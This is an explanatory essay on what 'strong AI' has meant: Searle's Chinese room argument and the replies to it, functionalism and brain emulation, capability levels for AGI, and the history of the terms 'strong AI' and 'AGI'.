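# What "strong AI" means, and how the dispute over its definition affects debate about AI timelines and risk

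## What different things do people mean by "strong AI"?

"Strong AI" is a term from the philosophy of artificial intelligence that has picked up at least three meanings. The American philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the thesis that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. In later popular use it means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, with or without a mind. Some people also use it for a machine that works like a brain. Two people can therefore agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is strong AI, because they are answering different questions:

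- *The mind question.* Does the machine really understand, believe or feel anything, or does it only behave as if it did?
- *The ability question.* How many kinds of task can it do, and how well?
- *The copying question.* Did its builders copy its design from a brain?

These meanings are easy to conflate. The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* combines copying the mind with having one. It describes strong AI as the attempt to build systems that "faithfully copy mental processes", then moves on to whether such a copy would be aware. Mark Gubrud, who coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, combined a different pair of meanings. His AGI had to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and reason well enough to replace people in industrial or military work.

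In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) treated Searle's thesis, comparisons with the brain and human-level performance as separate proposals. They agreed with the computing pioneer Alan Turing that whether a machine thinks is "orthogonal" to what it can do. They considered only ability, largely for the practical reason that researchers can measure it but have no agreed test for consciousness. That is a good reason for engineers to set aside the question of whether machines have minds, but it doesn't answer that question.

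### Programs, simulations and minds

A *program* is a list of instructions that determines what a machine does next. A coin-operated turnstile follows a very simple one with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push through the gate locks it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the general form of each instruction: in state S, on input I, go to state S′ and produce output O. In principle, a programmer could write a laptop's software as a table of these instructions, though it would be extremely long. The table doesn't specify whether the machine is made of steel or silicon.

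A *simulation* is a program whose output tracks some other process. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a simulation of understanding need not understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet. The comparison works only if understanding is like rain in this respect. Some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a pocket calculator imitates a clerk's addition and gets the actual sum.

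*Functionalism* is the view that what makes a state a pain or a belief is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) uses the example of a mousetrap, which can be anything that traps or kills mice, whether it uses a spring or glue. In a deliberately simplified account of pain, bodily injury tends to cause it, and it tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire for the state to stop. It also leads to wincing or moaning unless some stronger desire gets in the way. For a functionalist, any state with that role is pain, whether it occurs in a person or an android.

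Functionalists hold that being in pain requires more than behaving as if in pain. A skilled actor can wince and moan convincingly while feeling nothing. On the functionalist account, this is because the actor lacks the inner state that injury causes and that produces the worry and the desire. So functionalism differs, despite the similar name, from a *functional definition* of machine intelligence, which depends only on what a system can do or learn to do.

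If functionalism is right, the same mental process could occur in very different materials. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*. In computing, for example, the "copy" command does the same job on a phone and on a desktop machine, though no single physical process happens in every device that runs it. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as a possible biological example. People use the hippocampus to remember, while bees, which have no hippocampus, use structures called mushroom bodies.

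How common this is in nature is an empirical question, and critics think philosophers have overstated it. Philosophers often cite an experiment that redirected ferrets' optic nerves into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see to some degree, so the hearing tissue seemed to be supporting vision. But they saw much worse than normal ferrets, as Polger recounts, and their hearing cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so the tissue may not have been so different. If many such examples failed, that would weaken the case for minds in silicon, but it would not show that such minds are impossible, because animals are a small sample of the ways to build things.

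### Breadth and level of ability

Most discussion of how capable an AI is uses three terms. *Narrow AI* is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can handle a wide range of problems, usually at about human level. *Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than people at most or all cognitive tasks.

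These definitions combine generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and performance (how well it does them compared with people). Morris and colleagues put these on separate axes of a grid. Their performance scale runs from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill), "Expert" (at least the 90th) and "Exceptional" (at least the 99th) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone).

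The two measurements are independent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that no person can match a computer for speed and accuracy at arithmetic, so a pocket calculator is superhuman, but it is also extremely narrow. Morris and colleagues do not count calculator software as AI. Their grid lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess engine Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI". The ChatGPT of 2023, which they rated "Emerging AGI", had the opposite combination, since it was very broad but not very good at most things.

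Neither measurement has an obvious cut-off. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to a grid with only two columns, narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) takes up their criticism. The thresholds for AGI also vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several, including OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work and an older survey definition, the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

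Definitions of superintelligence differ even more. In the grid, a system qualifies if it outperforms every individual human at a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, requires it to outperform large organisations. The paper's rough benchmark is a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A system could easily meet the grid's definition without meeting this one.

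Writers use some related terms less consistently. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), they often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. The paper also uses "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, whereas for Searle, weak AI was the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. A chess program is narrow, but that does not make it weak AI in his sense. The question of whether a machine has a mind can also come up in discussions of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes the view that even a machine that passed every performance test for AGI would only be simulating intelligence if it lacked subjective experience.

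### Neural networks and copied brains

The term "neural network" makes the question of copying the brain look easier than it is. An *artificial neural network* is a large collection of simple arithmetic units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs improve. Real neurons come in many types and signal in brief electrical spikes whose timing matters. A typical artificial network has one type of unit, has no spikes and does not model time, according to a comparison by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Engineers also don't copy the wiring from a real brain. Morris and colleagues call these networks only "loosely inspired" by the brain, and add that the transformer, the network design behind current language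 models, succeeds without learning as people do.

*Whole brain emulation* would be software that reproduces a scanned brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Researchers would have to record how the neurons behave, map how they connect, and then run a model that combines the two, probably with a real or simulated body attached. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from simulation with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because it would reproduce the processes in the brain that produce the diarist's words, as well as the words themselves.

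Searle uses "simulation" more broadly, to include even a program that reproduces every neuron's firing, and this difference in usage causes a good deal of misunderstanding.

No one has yet emulated a human brain. Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, in enough detail to show single synapses, the junctions between neurons. Work on flies is further along. The company Eon Systems says it has connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated fly body. It had published the code for the brain model but had not released the link to the body when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press article based on a year of research, calls a human brain running on a computer likely within the next few decades.

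### A chess engine, a language model and a copied brain

Here is how three machines fare on the three questions. The last is imaginary: a faithful emulation of an ordinary adult.

| Machine | Does it have a mind? | How broad and how able is it? | Did its builders copy a brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Hardly anyone thinks so | Superhuman at one game | No |
| A current language model | Disputed | Very broad; superhuman at some tasks, poor at others | No |
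| Emulation of an ordinary adult | Yes, for most functionalists; no, for Searle | Broad, at ordinary human level | Yes |

Placing the language model in the middle cell needs defending, because *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* still counts generative AI as narrow. That stretches the word "narrow", given the recent feats Genewein and colleagues list. These include translating a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI.

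A system's ability therefore doesn't settle whether it works like a human brain or whether it has a mind. Stockfish beats every human player by looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the positions it reaches, a method nobody copied from a brain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that other superhuman systems, such as AlphaFold, also appear to work quite differently from people. Few people would take strength at chess as proof of a mind. The ability to do everything a person does would probably be better evidence than any single skill, but how much better depends on what one thinks a mind is. People who agree about what a language model can do still disagree about whether it understands language at all.

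Copying a brain does not guarantee a particular level of ability, because that depends on whose brain it is. An emulated fruit fly would feed and groom itself. An emulated human adult would be a generalist but would lose to Stockfish every time. Its owners could get more work out of it by running it faster or making a thousand copies, but they could do the same with any other program. Copying alone also does not settle whether the result has a mind, because that depends on which theory is right. A faithful enough copy has a mind according to functionalism, but the same copy has none if Searle is right that a program by itself never suffices for understanding.

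Finally, a machine with a mind would not have to be clever. Searle finds it natural to credit dogs with mental states, and a machine with a dog's mind would fail every definition of AGI given above. Its mind would not have to come from a copied brain either. Searle and the functionalists agree on this. He allows that Martians made of quite different stuff might think, and they allow that a silicon machine might.

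## What did Searle mean by strong AI, and what did he say about copying the brain?

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle used "strong AI" for two claims, that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program explains how people understand things. He contrasted this with "weak" or "cautious" AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, partly because a psychologist who writes a theory as a program has to make it precise enough to test. He had no objection to weak AI.

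One of the two claims could be true without the other. A machine might understand stories by a method that people don't use, and then its program would not explain how people understand them.

Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but anyone who knows about restaurants will answer no. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a store of general information about what happens in restaurants.

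It is unclear who believed in strong AI. Searle was careful not to attribute it to Schank. Schank did write that his program understood stories, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant that it could build a chain of causes and effects representing the events. By 2015 he held that no computer understands what people tell it. The view fits the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon better, since they claimed in 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, thought the label unfortunate and complained in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) that nobody was ready to call "strong AI" their own position. He recast it as *computationalism*, the widely held theory that mental states are states of a running program, whatever hardware it runs on.

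### Inside the Chinese room

Searle tests a theory of the mind by imagining what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes. For Schank's program, this means carrying out the program by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and to him the characters are meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes.
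3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules about which symbols to hand back in response.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

He also answers questions about stories in English, his native language. Suppose the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. To someone outside reading his answers, the Chinese ones are then as good as the English ones, but he understands only the English stories.

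Searle concludes that the claim about understanding is false. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so if this doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand Chinese either. He is more cautious about whether the program helps explain human understanding. It can't be the whole explanation, since it can run without any understanding. He accepts as an "empirical possibility" that such a program is part of what happens when he reads English, but says nobody has given any reason to believe it.

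Some critics replied that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agrees, and says he understands English better than French, and French better than German. But he says the computer, like his car and his adding machine, understands nothing at all.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, later turned the story into a short argument:

- Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols on the basis of their shape (*syntax*).
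- Minds have contents. A thought is about something (*semantics*).
- Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
- Therefore, programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

The Chinese room is Searle's evidence for the premise that syntax is not enough. He stressed that supporters of strong AI, in his sense, think a computer with the right program *must* have a mind, not just that it might, because there is nothing more to having a mind than running the program. A single case of the program running without understanding would refute that view.

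### Does the whole system understand?

The most common objection, the *systems reply*, is that the system as a whole understands Chinese, even though the man alone doesn't. The system consists of the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. He plays the role of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese on its own.

Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The man still doesn't understand a word, and Searle infers that the system doesn't either, because everything in the system is now in the man. He adds that the reply would force us to credit the stomach with understanding, since we can describe digestion as information processing too.

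The best later defence of the systems reply is partly a point of logic. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland argues that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the system fails to, just as a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. Having the man memorise the rules answers this objection only if a person can do everything that any part of him can. As a counterexample, Copeland imagines researchers who kidnap a man and, without harming his other faculties, get a small patch of his cortex to prove theorems in tense logic (the logic of time). The man still can't prove the theorems himself, or make sense of the proofs when he sees them on a screen.

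Copeland argues only that Searle hasn't shown that the system doesn't understand Chinese. Block makes the same point in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, using an example about uranium instead of pyjamas, and then goes further. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, he holds that the man doesn't understand Chinese but implements a system that does.

This seems less strange if one imagines a longer conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by the philosopher David Cole, in which people outside the room ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "Where do you live?" The answers will not give Searle's height or address. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, drawing on a different set of memories, and deny knowing any Chinese. So if running the program creates a mind, it is not Searle's, and asking him whether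 he understands won't settle whether that mind does.

Searle gave another answer in a 1982 exchange with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books. He accepted the distinction between a system and its parts, but objected that neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. This objection restates his premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. The Chinese room was his evidence for that premise, so he can't use the premise to defend the Chinese room.

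Searle might instead say that the premise is true by definition, as he partly does in 1990. That may well be so for symbols on a page, but a running computer is a physical machine in which one state causes the next. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

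Harnad gives the best defence of Searle. He argues that if mental states are just states of a program, then everything that runs the program must have them, including Searle once he has memorised the rules. Searle can check whether he understands Chinese, and he finds that he doesn't. Harnad considers it desperate to suggest that memorising a lot of meaningless symbols would give Searle a second mind that he doesn't know about. But if running the right program creates a mind, we should expect a second mind when a man runs that program in his head. Finding this incredible is a reason to doubt computationalism but doesn't refute it, and Harnad concedes that the argument is not a proof.

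So Searle's argument doesn't refute strong AI, though it does show that the thesis has very odd consequences and that perfect answers alone don't prove understanding. The systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands, either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls the debate inconclusive. That seems right about whether strong AI is true, but it seems to overrate Searle's argument.

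Recent progress in AI has affected Searle's argument less than one might expect. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* says large language models have "fatally undermined" it, but Searle assumed from the start that his imaginary program had perfect Chinese, so fluency can't refute him. The models have answered one old complaint, that a program able to converse like a person was science fiction. A better case against Searle would have to rest on what happens inside the models, and he would reply that this is still computation.

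### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Other critics agreed that Schank's program understood nothing and proposed better machines. One was a robot with a camera for eyes and a computer controlling its limbs, so that its symbols would have some connection to the things they stand for. Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms and legs, but he knows none of this and understands no more than before. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that another kind might work.

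The machine in the *brain simulator reply* is much more like a person. Its program simulates every neuron firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. If we deny that the machine understands the story, wouldn't we have to deny that she does?

Before answering, Searle remarks that this is an odd proposal for a supporter of strong AI to make, because he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. On this view, the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to hardware, and a programmer can understand a program without studying the chips that run it. If researchers first needed to know how the brain worked, he writes, "we wouldn't bother with AI".

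This remark is a good point about explanation. Even if the simulation understood Chinese, its program would describe neurons firing, so anyone who wanted to know *how* it understood would still have to study neurons. But the remark doesn't show that the simulation wouldn't understand. A functionalist can think that brain research is the quickest way to find the right program and still hold that any machine running that program would have a mind.

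To show that a brain simulator wouldn't understand Chinese, Searle replaces the computer with a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man in the room looks up in his English rule book which valves to open and close, and once he has turned the right ones, the answer comes out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it obvious that the pipes don't. To the objection that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle replies that the man could memorise the layout and do all the "neuron firings" in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that a brain simulator is "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because it reproduces the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

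The water pipes are less convincing than the original room, where Searle could at least report from the inside that he didn't understand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the man with the pipes is only helping the machinery along, and the argument relies on our feeling that waterworks don't understand things. Three centuries ago, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz similarly imagined walking inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts pushing one another. But failing to find understanding among the parts is poor evidence that the whole lacks it, because a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only squirts of chemicals, and brains do understand things.

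Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, raised a harder case, in which surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. You would go on talking exactly as you do now, but Pylyshyn suggested that, on Searle's view, you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. That sounds absurd, but Searle need not accept it. The chips are physical parts with causal powers, and Searle accepts that, for all we know, a machine made of silicon could think. He can therefore allow that you would still mean what you say, provided he denies that this would be so just because the chips ran the right program.

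Searle's critics also imagined combining these machines into a robot with a brain simulator in its skull and behaviour indistinguishable from a person's. Searle admits that we would find it "irresistible" to credit such a robot with a mind, but says we would stop once we learned that a program fully accounted for its behaviour. One objection is that we should treat the robot as we treat other people, since we also know their minds only from their behaviour. Searle replies that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He dismisses the objection rather quickly. If a visiting alien spoke fluent English, we would probably decide that it understood us without waiting for a brain scan.

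### Causal powers and artificial brains

Searle's alternative to strong AI starts from the premise that brains cause minds. He argues that anything else that causes a mind must therefore have causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's. He compares this to an electric engine, which needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, but can work in a completely different way. So he doesn't insist on neurons. He thinks it is an empirical question whether something else could do the same job, like whether some chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

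Searle argues that a program alone cannot produce these powers. In his view, even a simulation of the brain accurate to the last synapse would lack them, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet.

In The New York Review of Books, Dennett reported that Searle had conceded to him that a program running on a chip could, in principle, control a human body exactly as a brain does. The brain's remaining powers would then make no difference to anything the body did, including what it said about its own feelings. Dennett asked where their physical effects would show up, and said he didn't believe in such powers. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed by different means. Similarly, two systems could behave alike although only one had a mind.

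The locomotive comparison shows that Searle's view is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone identify the brain's causal powers. An engineer can open up a locomotive and see which kind it is because we know how both kinds work. Searle never says which properties of the brain produce understanding, so someone who built an artificial brain couldn't check whether it had them.

His view of artificial minds is still more permissive than his reputation suggests. Towards the end of the 1980 paper, Searle asks and answers a series of questions:

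- *Could a machine think?* Yes, because people are machines that think.
- *Could a man-made machine think?* Yes, if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and perhaps if it used some other chemistry.
- *Could a digital computer think?* Yes, but only in the trivial sense that we can also describe a brain as running programs.
- *Could something think solely because it ran the right program?* No.

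Strong AI, in the original sense, is the view that running the right program is enough by itself for understanding. Suppose one laboratory builds neurons with the same chemistry as ours and assembles them into a brain that understands Chinese. Another laboratory runs a program on water pipes and finds that this alone is enough for understanding. Only the second result would confirm strong AI. The artificial brain would be a thinking machine, but its builders would have copied the brain's causal powers as well as its program.

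### The charge of redefinition

Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley thought this conceded everything they wanted. Their *many mansions reply* was that AI need not use digital computers, which are just the technology of the day. If thinking requires special causal processes, they argued, engineers will eventually build devices that have them, and those devices will be artificial intelligence.

Searle says he has no real objection to the reply, except that it trivialises strong AI by "redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition". He was interested in the precise thesis that mental processes are computations on formal symbols, which could turn out to be false. Under the new definition, if programs failed and artificial neurons succeeded, the neurons would count as AI too, so the claim could not be false. His objections would no longer apply because the claim would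 no longer be testable.

Searle is right that critics can't save the thesis about programs by pointing to machines in general. But the critics were talking about *artificial intelligence*, and in ordinary English that surely includes an intelligent machine made of artificial neurons. Searle had said early in the paper that he would use "AI" to mean the strong version, so the narrow meaning was partly his own stipulation. His critics were free to use the term more broadly, as long as they didn't claim to be defending the same thesis.

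Searle's own definition also changed somewhat. In 1982 he wrote in The New York Review of Books that strong AI consisted of three theses: the mind is just a computer program, the neurophysiology of the brain is irrelevant to it, and passing the Turing test is conclusive proof of mental states. (In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.) This list no longer explicitly included the claim that programs explain human understanding. It did treat neurophysiology as irrelevant to the mind, so an artificial brain that thinks because of its neurophysiology would count against strong AI.

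The 1980 paper also uses "strong AI" in a second, much broader sense. In the abstract, Searle puts "strong AI" in brackets after the phrase "literally to create intentionality artificially". He says that nobody could do this by writing programs alone, because the machine would also need the brain's causal powers. *Intentionality* is the philosophers' word for the way mental states are about things, as a belief can be about the weather. In this sense, strong AI is a goal that engineers might reach by building an artificial brain. But in the next paragraph he writes that strong AI is "not about machines but about programs", which makes it a theory that building an artificial brain could not show to be true. The broad sense is also very close to the one he rejects as a redefinition in his answer to the many mansions reply.

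Searle clearly needs the narrow sense, since his whole argument is about programs. He may have used the bracketed term in the abstract only as shorthand for what supporters of strong AI were trying to do. When he restated his conclusion in 1990, he wrote that any "artificial brain" would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, but he did not call the attempt to build one "strong AI".

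## How did "strong AI" come to mean human-level AI?

By 2005 "strong AI" could mean a machine with the full range of human abilities, whether or not it had a mind. Nobody seems to have explicitly proposed this meaning, the way Searle had proposed his. Writers gradually changed his definition, often while explaining it to beginners, and some kept using the old meaning long after others had adopted the new one.

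### The textbook version

Many computer scientists know the terms from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, in an edition from the early 2000s, gives two hypotheses. The *weak AI hypothesis* is that machines could act as if they were intelligent. The *strong AI hypothesis* is that machines that act this way are actually thinking, not just simulating thought.

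Russell and Norvig's strong hypothesis is still about minds, but it drops two parts of Searle's thesis. It doesn't require the program to explain how people think, and it covers machines in general rather than only programs. Because of the second change, an artificial brain that behaved intelligently and really thought would support their hypothesis but not strong AI in Searle's narrow sense.

Russell and Norvig changed the meaning of "weak AI" much more than that of "strong AI". Their weak hypothesis is entirely about how cleverly machines can behave, but a psychologist who used computers only to study the mind could accept Searle's weak AI while expecting computers never to become very clever.

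Under Russell and Norvig's definitions, a machine that could do everything a person can do would establish only the *weak* hypothesis. They discuss chess, medical diagnosis and open-ended conversation under the heading of weak AI, and they judged the computers of the time very poor at conversation. A chatbot that can talk about almost anything is therefore a success for weak AI by their definitions, but a step towards strong AI by the popular definition that was spreading in the same years.

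Russell and Norvig also report that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one, as long as their programs work. They compare "Can machines think?" with "Can machines swim?" In English, submarines don't swim, but the Russian word for swimming applies to ships, and naval engineers can ignore the difference. This indifference may have made it easier for "strong AI" to change its meaning. Researchers who didn't care about Searle's question had little reason to defend his name for it, which would explain why so few engineers objected, though this is a guess.

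Lecturers have kept using the textbook's definitions. *Philosophy of AI* (Ljunglöf, 2013), a set of slides on Russell and Norvig's chapters, defines strong AI as the belief that machines that act intelligently "are actually thinking". *Philosophical Foundations of AI* (Tompits, 2023), used to teach students at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, presents almost the same two hypotheses.

### From a thesis to a goal

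The ability meaning had already appeared in print outside the textbook by 2000. That year Copeland, a critic of the Chinese room argument, divided AI research into three kinds. *Strong AI* aims to duplicate human intellectual abilities. *Applied AI* aims to make useful products. *Cognitive simulation*, which is roughly what Searle had called weak AI, uses computers to test theories about how people think.

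Copeland uses "strong AI" for a goal that researchers pursue. A goal can't be true or false, so Searle's argument can't refute it in the way it was meant to refute a thesis. Searle had already used the phrase for a goal in the abstract of his 1980 paper, where he applied it to the attempt to create intentionality artificially. But that goal was a machine whose states are about something, whereas Copeland meant a machine with human abilities.

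*Answers to Questions about Artificial Intelligence* (Crabbe, Dubey and Kantrowitz, 2001), a list of frequently asked questions for the internet discussion group comp.ai, mixes the two meanings. It defines strong AI as "the bold claim" that computers can think at a level at least equal to humans. It defines weak AI as the more modest claim that programmers can add some "thinking-like" features to computers to make them more useful, and gives speech recognition and drive-by-wire cars as examples.

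This is still a claim about thinking, as Searle's was. But Searle's thesis didn't specify how well a program had to think, and a program that understood only one simple story would have proved it. When the claim is about thinking as well as people do, a reader can easily take the level to be the important part, especially since Crabbe and colleagues declined to say what "think" meant. Their weak AI had also changed, from Searle's tools for psychologists to tools for drivers and office workers.

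Three years later, the entry in *Artificial Intelligence FAQ* (Crabbe, Dubey and Kantrowitz, 2004) kept the claim about human-level thinking and added that computers might "possibly even be conscious of themselves". In this case, the idea of a machine mind returned as an optional part of the definition, even as human-level ability was becoming the main meaning.

### Kurzweil and the brain

In an article on reverse-engineering the brain, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil treats general artificial intelligence, "so-called strong AI" and human-level AI as the same thing. The "so-called" suggests that he was repeating an existing usage. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), a summary of a Forbes piece, likewise describes "strong" AI as machine intelligence "with the full range of human intelligence".

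His Forbes forecast covered both hardware and software, and he based both parts on the brain. On hardware, he estimated that doing the work of all the brain's regions would take about 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations a second. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 100 trillion (10^14), a hundredth of that. He concluded from the chip industry's projections that hardware capable of 10 quadrillion calculations a second would cost $1,000 by around 2020.

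For the software, Kurzweil planned to find the principles of human intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain, which means inferring how it works from its parts and their activity. He said that the resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling each year, and that researchers already had mathematical models of a few dozen regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons. He expected effective models of most of the brain within two decades.

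Kurzweil uses the brain both to estimate how much computing power is enough and as a source of design ideas. The summary, however, describes "strong AI" only by the range of the machine's intelligence. If engineers had reached the same abilities by some unrelated method, Kurzweil could have said that strong AI had arrived and that he had been wrong about how it would be built. Something like this has happened with language models, which have developed a very broad range of abilities without anyone first working out how the brain produces language.

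Still, people who learned the phrase from Kurzweil saw it alongside brain scans and neuron counts, and could reasonably have concluded that a strong AI was a machine built like a brain. It would be hard to show how many did, but this is a likely source of that meaning of the term.

Kurzweil's usage also nearly reverses Searle's. Searle had thought the whole appeal of strong AI was that it let people understand minds without studying brains. Twenty-five years later, Kurzweil recommended studying brains in order to build strong AI. Both positions make sense, because Searle was describing a theory of the mind and Kurzweil an engineering project, but a reader who didn't notice the change in meaning would be confused.

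### The two coinages of "AGI"

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" offered an alternative to "strong AI", and people coined it independently at least twice. The first known use is in a 1997 paper by Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper warned that two technologies could set off an arms race: manufacturing by tiny machines that copy themselves, and AI good enough to run arms factories and armies without people.

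Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, thought that people had always limited the scale of war because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars", however much their leaders want more weapons. A machine that could replace them would have none of these limits, and its owners could copy it without a "20-year educational process". He concluded that a machine with merely human intelligence would probably surpass human capability.

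His definition of "advanced artificial general intelligence", in the full text of *Nanotechnology and International Security*, has three conditions:

- The system rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed.
- It can acquire general knowledge, manipulate it and reason with it.
- It is usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

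Gubrud writes that systems meeting the first condition may be "modeled on the human brain" but don't have to be. They also don't have to be "conscious" or have any other competence that their work doesn't require. They must be able to replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to bypass human equivalence.

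So the first definition of AGI separated ability from both consciousness and copying the brain, more clearly than most later uses of "strong AI" have. But a machine much simpler than a brain would fail the definition's first condition, even if it could do all the same jobs and had everything Gubrud says matters. He probably assumed that anything so capable would have to be at least as complex as a brain.

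Few people seem to have noticed the phrase. It became popular only after Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, needed a title for a book. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection, provisionally titled "Real AI", on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

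Accounts differ on who suggested the term. In AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*, Goertzel is less certain and says it was either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI researcher, and that both may think they invented it. Voss told Intel's podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg decided on it together. Probably nobody can settle this now, but all the accounts trace the phrase to the same search for a title. Goertzel thinks the term was obvious and jokes that someone will turn out to have published it decades earlier.

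The title "Real AI" would have insulted a good part of the field by implying that its work wasn't real AI. That included some of Goertzel's own work, since he was also applying machine learning to genetic data and to the analysis of chat messages. He would now call that work narrow AI, but he considered it real AI too. The title would also have been provocative at a time when ambitious AI was out of fashion. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that someone who talked about building thinking machines during the slump of the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase".

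He rejected "strong AI", Kurzweil's term, for several reasons:

- Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly rude to the people who built existing systems. Deep Blue, he points out, is a rather strong chess player.
- Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but those words aren't opposites.
- Philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else.

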